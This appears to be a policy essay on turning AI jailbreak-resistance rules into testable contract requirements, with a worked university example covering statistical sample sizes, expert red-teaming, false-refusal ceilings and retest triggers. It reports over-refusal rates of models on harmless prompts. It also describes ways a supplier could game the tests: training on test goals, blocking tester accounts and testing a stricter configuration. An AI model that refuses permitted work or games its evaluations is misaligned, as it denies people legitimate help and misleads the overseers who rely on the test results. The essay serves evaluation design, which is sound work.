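The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal language on robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". To fail a system under that wording, a tester needs a numerical threshold from another source. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which fits prompt injection better than a jailbreak by a paying customer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring, so a buyer would need to check which date applies to its product.

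The threshold could come from a European standard. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing documents on the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems. Once the EU recognizes such a standard, a supplier that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Testers could then apply the standard's tests and limits, provided that it specifies them instead of instructing someone else to choose them.

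General-purpose models have separate rules, and Article 55 requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" for those that pose systemic risk. An inspector could fail a developer for having no records of such testing, but not for a model's poor results in it. These obligations have applied since August 2025, and Enterprise DNA reports that they became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarizes Measure 5.1 as having signatories use mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" so that systemic risks are acceptable. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarizes Measure 4.2 as having them base release decisions on whether they deem a model's risks acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria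 for acceptable risk and submits its framework to the EU's AI Office. A tester could therefore fail a model under the Code only if the developer had put a testable limit in its framework.

California's law SB 53 has the same feature. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The possible fine makes a published number more meaningful, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to replace "fewer than 1 in 20" with "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

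In the United States, federal guidance leaves each organization to set its own threshold. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by NIST, the national standards institute, is voluntary and "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's testing center could help buyers compare models by publishing its findings, but a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) refers to reports that the center has been told to stop doing so.

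The White House has written its own framework but hasn't made public any numbers it may contain. On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to develop it. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the order creates no mandatory licensing, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August, the White House announced that the framework was finished but disclosed neither the metrics nor a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open-weight models, whose safeguards are the hardest to repair after release.

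The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the benchmarking may be classified, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Government testers may be able to fail a model under these rules, but an independent tester can't, and a small developer can't find out in advance how its model would do. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the rules. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's early November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

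There are decent reasons to keep test questions secret, as MLCommons does, and a list of the cyberattacks that most worry the government could help its enemies. Those reasons apply much less to the pass mark, the definition of a covered model or the name of the person who hears appeals. Publishing these would also help officials. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how, in the dispute over Fable 5, the government improvised and conveyed its concerns about the safeguards through informal channels.

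The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is public but even less testable, because it gives testers no criterion for failing a system. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common risk limits.

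For now, a buyer that wants a numerical threshold has to put it in the contract. Unlike the developer, the buyer doesn't profit from a lenient threshold on jailbreaks, but it may not care much about harm to outsiders. A company that buys a coding assistant suffers more from false refusals than from malware that a stranger writes with the same model. There is a good case for a government to set the minimum for harms to the public and for buyers to add to it.

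### A ceiling on false refusals

Whoever sets the limit on jailbreaks also has to limit false refusals, because a system that refuses everything passes any attack test. BioTIER measures both, using dangerous prompts and 144 harmless ones that a model should always answer.

| Model | Refused dangerous prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% |
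| Grok 4.20, first run | 80.2% | 2–5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | At most about 2% |

Every model that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts in the first round also refused more than 10% of the harmless ones. If a buyer had required at least 90% correct behavior on both sets, all 52 models would have failed.

These rates overstate what most users experience. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the dangerous ones, such as general questions about virology or the history of bioweapons, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made most of their mistakes on those ten. A model can also refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 points, its behavior on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. A supplier that blames a high false refusal rate on the need for safety should therefore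 have to explain why a better filter wouldn't help.

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false refusals for Fable 5 by setting a larger safety margin than it had for earlier models. It sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The filters are meant to block the first two categories and allow benign requests, such as debugging or analyzing logs. Anthropic counts any benign requests they block as false positives. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

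A buyer and Anthropic could disagree about whether a blocked scan of a public website is a false refusal, since the user did nothing wrong but the filter did what its designers intended. Setting a separate limit for each category of task is easier than settling this. For instance, the requirement might let the product block at most 2% of a fixed set of benign tasks and 25% of a set of low-risk dual-use tasks. It should also say whether sending the request to a weaker model counts as a block. The sets have to be fairly large. Even no false refusals on 144 prompts would only support a claim that the false refusal rate is below about 2.1%, if the prompts are a fair sample.

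The right ceiling depends on the harm. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful and 1 million harmless requests a month. A stricter filter would block 99% of the harmful requests instead of 95%, but also 3% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. Each month it would stop 40 more harmful requests and refuse 20,000 more harmless ones, or 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That would be well worth it if the harmful requests sought help with a pandemic pathogen, but not if they sought help finding a minor software flaw that a free scanner detects, where the stricter filter could leave defenders worse off.

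Vetted access can ease the conflict. Marshall and colleagues would have the model refuse the most dangerous prompts from nearly everybody but answer the 149 prompts on dual-use research for verified scientists. A buyer could then set a strict limit on jailbreaks for the public app and a strict limit on false refusals for the verified tier. The tester would also have to attack the verified tier and its identity checks, because an attacker with a scientist's account could get the dual-use answers without a jailbreak.

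## A requirement written out in full, with its test

Suppose a university is buying a hosted chat assistant for its students, and the draft contract includes the clause "the assistant must resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons". The university can turn this clause into five requirements and a test plan. The contract terms, products and test results in this example are illustrative.

### From one sentence to five requirements

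Most of the draft's words need only a definition:

| Words in the draft | Definition in the contract |
|---|---|
| "The assistant" | Version 4.1 with the filters of 1 March, as students receive it, including any other model that answers in its place |
| "Attempts" | Messages from someone with a student account and public information, but without the model's weights |
| "Help" | A response that gives specific, usable guidance toward the attacker goal, in the opinion of two chemists (a third decides if they disagree) |
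| "Chemical weapons" | A secret pool of 600 attacker goals, kept by an independent tester |

Two chemists should approve every goal before the test. When Timm and colleagues had specialists review FAR.AI's goals, the reviewers partly disagreed about how viable and harmful the chemistry requests were, because many procedures also have legitimate industrial uses. Such disagreements are much easier to settle before anyone knows which goals the product failed on.

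The chemists also make the final judgment on each response, because an automated judge is only a proxy for the expert opinion that Chouldechova and colleagues treat as the real criterion. FAR.AI's automated evaluators wrongly counted 7.6% of failed chemical attacks as successes, their highest rate in any domain. At that rate, they would miscount about 125 of 1,650 failed attacks. The chemists therefore read every response that isn't a plain refusal.

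"Resist" is the hard word, and it takes five requirements to replace it:

1. Ten jailbreak techniques, which the tester fixes beforehand, shall succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts at goals like those in the pool, with 95% confidence.
2. Six independent experts shall find no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 54 of 72 goals from the pool. Each expert has 40 hours, a description of the safeguards and ten replacement accounts.
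3. No finding above level 1 on the contract's severity scale shall be open on the delivery date.
4. The assistant shall refuse fewer than 2% of ordinary chemistry questions, with 95% confidence.
5. The supplier shall block any finding above level 1, or switch off the affected function, within 24 hours of a report, and complete a repair within seven days. Certain events shall trigger a new test.

The first requirement covers known attacks that take little effort. The second covers attackers who adapt, and the third covers a narrow jailbreak that unlocks only one or two very dangerous answers. The fourth keeps the supplier from meeting the first three by blocking chemistry altogether.

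The third requirement needs a scale that chemists can apply. Anthropic's scale covers only cyber misuse. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The university's scale is simpler, measuring only capability gain relative to a dated list of other tools. A level 1 finding saves a trained chemist some time. A level 2 finding gives a trained chemist help that the listed tools don't, and a level 3 finding gives such help to someone without training.

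### How many attempts the first requirement needs

Testing a 1% limit takes 299 trials if the plan allows no failures (successful attacks), or 473 if it allows one. Both numbers assume that the trials are independent. The formulas for them are in ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), a guide for engineers who test components and materials.

Ten attempts at one goal are not independent trials, because a model that recognizes the request as dangerous will probably refuse all ten times, while a model with a gap in its safety training may comply repeatedly. Treating the attempts as independent is an error that statisticians call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, discusses this error.

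The usual correction is to multiply the number of trials by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of attempts per goal, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups, here the goals. If ρ is 0, attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals, and if ρ is 1, every attempt at a goal has the same result.

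With ten attempts per goal and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The tester needs 299 × 5.5, or about 1,645 attempts, which rounds up to 1,650 (165 goals with ten attempts each).

| Attempts per goal | Design effect if ρ = 0.5 | Attempts needed | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 3 | 897 | 180 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1,645 | 165 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 7,625 | 153 |

Trying each goal more than once reduces the number of goals needed, which helps because goals are expensive for chemists to approve, but the benefit soon levels off. With ρ = 0.5, the tester needs at least 150 goals no matter how often each one is tried, so FAR.AI's 72 chemical goals would be too few for this limit. The goals also have to differ from one another, because ten rewordings of one request count as little more than one goal.

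The tester has to estimate ρ in advance, because a test in which every attack fails contains no information about it. One way is to run a pilot on a weaker model that the attacks break. In an unrelated study of when models name individual people, *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 responses (20 per prompt) were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. With that value, the university would need 100 goals at ten attempts each, compared with 299 if ρ were 1. The pilot should use the chemists' yes-or-no verdicts, because *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the correlation between numerical scores can't replace the correlation between pass-or-fail results.

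The design effect is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each goal its own chance of success. In this example, the approximation is conservative. If the true rate were 1% and ρ were 0.5, a product would have about a 0.8% chance of getting through 165 goals without a successful attack under the beta-binomial model. In the worst pattern with the same average and correlation, attacks succeed half the time on about 2% of goals and never on the rest. The chance is then about 3.7%, still below the 5% that the contract allows.

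A plan that allows one failure would take about 2,602 attempts (473 × 5.5) on 261 goals. The plan should allow one failed goal rather than one failed attempt, because one weak goal can produce several successful attacks.

### The pass rule

The university chooses the plan with no allowed failures and writes the pass rule into the contract before testing starts, because letting the supplier switch plans after seeing results would make the test easier to pass. Suppose the supplier could stop after 299 independent trials if no attack had succeeded, or continue to 473 if one had. A product with a true rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, even though each plan is valid by itself.

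The product passes only if it meets all five requirements. The rule for each is as follows:

- For fixed attacks, the chemists confirm no success in 1,650 attempts. The tester reruns any attempt that fails because of a technical fault.
- For expert attacks, none of the six experts finds a universal jailbreak.
- For severity, the chemists rate everything that the tester and the experts find, and nothing above level 1 is open on the delivery date.
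- For false refusals, the assistant refuses at most 12 of 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions. A product that really refused 2% would do this well less than 5% of the time, while one that refused 1% would pass about 79% of the time.
- For repair, the supplier meets both deadlines in a drill, using a weakness that the tester has planted.

The contract also has to name the unit the tester counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which the university's first requirement limits.

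The tester draws the 165 goals at random from the pool because the university cares about more than those particular requests. NIST's report AI 800-3 likewise distinguishes performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Without a random draw, the 95% confidence wouldn't extend beyond the goals in the test.

The expert test supports a much weaker statistical claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts hundreds of messages from one expert, each based on the last reply, as a single trial. Six experts therefore provide six trials, and if all six experts fail, the university can be 95% confident only that fewer than 39% of similar experts would succeed in 40 hours. Getting that limit below 10% would take 29 experts.

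The choice of experts matters as well as the number. Suppose one kind of expert breaks 90% of poorly protected products and 10% of well-protected ones. Failure is then nine times as likely with a well-protected product as with a poorly protected one. If the expert broke 85% of well-protected products instead, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely, and the university would learn very little from it. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring testers for their technical record, paying them large sums for success, and excluding anyone with a stake in the company.

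### Two products go through the test

| Requirement | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 99 successes, on 24 goals | No successes |
| Experts | Two universal jailbreaks, after 3 and 11 hours | One universal jailbreak, after 31 hours, which works on 58 of 72 goals |
| Severity | Two findings at level 3 | One finding at level 2 |
| False refusals | 4 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 |
| Repair drill | Blocked after five days | Blocked after 6 hours, repaired after three days |
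| Verdict | Fail | Fail |

Product A fails clearly. Attacks succeeded in 6% of attempts. With a design effect of 5.5, the 1,650 attempts give as much information as 300 independent ones, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.3% to 8.7%. That whole range is above 1%, which makes bad luck a poor explanation. A single success would also have failed the product, but it would have meant only that the supplier hadn't shown a rate below 1%. Product A refuses very few ordinary questions, so its supplier may be able to make the filters stricter without breaking the fourth requirement. The product would then need to go through the whole test again.

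Product B would have passed if the contract had contained only the first and fourth requirements, because the fixed attacks all failed and the product answers nearly all ordinary chemistry questions. But one expert needed less than a working week to get past its safeguards on most of the goals. The expert's success is consistent with the first result. The ten techniques do seem to work less than 1% of the time, but a skilled person can find another one that works.

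A test with six people is imprecise. A product that only 5% of such experts can break would fail about 26% of the time, and a product that 20% of them can break would pass about 26% of the time. The supplier of Product B therefore has some grounds to object that it was unlucky to get the expert who broke it. But it still has to repair the jailbreak before delivery. The jailbreak exists whether or not finding it took luck, and other people can use it once someone shares it.

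After the repair, the expert who found the jailbreak tries to get around the fix, and six new experts repeat the test. The contract allows one such retest in six months. If it allowed three rounds in total and accepted a pass in any of them, a product that 20% of experts can break would pass about 60% of the time, even if the supplier had improved nothing between rounds.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the product as it was on the day, so the fifth requirement lists the events that make the result out of date:

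| Event | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or further training of the current one | All five requirements |
| A change to the filters, standing instructions or default settings | Fixed attacks and false refusals |
| A new feature, such as image uploads | Fixed attacks, experts and false refusals, using the new feature |
| A newly published technique that breaks a comparable product | Fixed attacks with the new technique added, and 20 hours each from two experts |
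| A confirmed finding above level 1 | The same jailbreak after repair, and a new attempt by its finder |
| Six months since the last full test | All five requirements |

Some of these events are outside the supplier's control. The UK AI Security Institute similarly lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards as an outside development that affects when to test. The six-month limit is there because a hosted product can change without anyone announcing it.

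The second row would be unworkable for a supplier that updates its filters every 24 hours, as the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example does, because it would require 1,650 attacks and 1,000 ordinary questions every day. The contract could let the supplier run its own automated check after each routine update and have the tester repeat the tests for the two requirements once a month. The tester would still have to act at once if the supplier removed or loosened a filter.

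The repair deadline should depend on how quickly someone could use a jailbreak to do harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold, so a one-month repair period was short enough. They note that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. The university has no such simulation for its subject, so its 24-hour deadline is a cautious choice.

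### Passing the test without being safe

A supplier could meet the wording of these requirements and miss their purpose. The easiest way is to train the model on the test. The supplier's servers receive every prompt, so it could teach the model to refuse those 165 goals and do nothing about similar ones. The contract closes this gap with the following clause:

> The tester shall draw new goals from the secret pool for each test and shall not reuse them. The supplier shall not train on test traffic, except to repair a reported jailbreak.

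Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer follows a similar rule about training on its testers' prompts. The tester can check for violations by rerunning the old goals with 165 new ones. Suppose attacks succeeded on none of the old goals and eight of the new ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Testing on a computer that the supplier can't see into would be safer still. In July, NIST (2026) announced a program that tests volunteered AI models on hidden data in a closed environment. A hosted assistant is harder to test this way, because the supplier would have to move its filters and monitoring into that environment too.

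A supplier could also identify the tester's accounts and block them. If it closed an account after the first attack and the tester counted every later attempt as a failed attack, the product would get a nearly perfect score without its safeguards having done anything.

> The tester shall use ordinary student accounts that the supplier cannot identify. If an attempt fails only because an account is closed, the tester shall repeat it from another account.

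This is easy for the university to arrange, since it issues the accounts. The supplier still gets credit for closing accounts in the expert test, where each expert has only ten replacements. Clymer and colleagues' method of adding time to testers' records instead of closing their accounts would be more efficient. But the supplier would have to know which accounts belong to testers, and it could then treat those accounts differently in other ways.

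The third trick is to test a stricter configuration than the one on sale. FAR.AI ran most of its tests at high reasoning levels, and noted that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. A supplier could also test at a high level, then deliver the product at a lower one, which is cheaper to run. Or it could use a strict filter for the attacks and a lenient one for the ordinary chemistry questions, passing each requirement with a different configuration.

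> The tester shall test the product as students receive it, at the least protected setting a student can select. The tester shall send the attacks and the ordinary questions in random order from the same accounts. Each month after delivery, the tester shall try one attack on each of 30 new goals.

The monthly check is small, but it can detect a large change. If the supplier loosened the filters so much that 10% of attacks succeeded, the check would have about a 96% chance of detecting this in the first month. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be about 45% each month. A year of monthly checks uses 360 goals. The fixed attacks use another 165 and the experts use 72, which brings the total to 597 of the 600 in the pool, so the university also has to budget for new goals in case anything triggers a retest.
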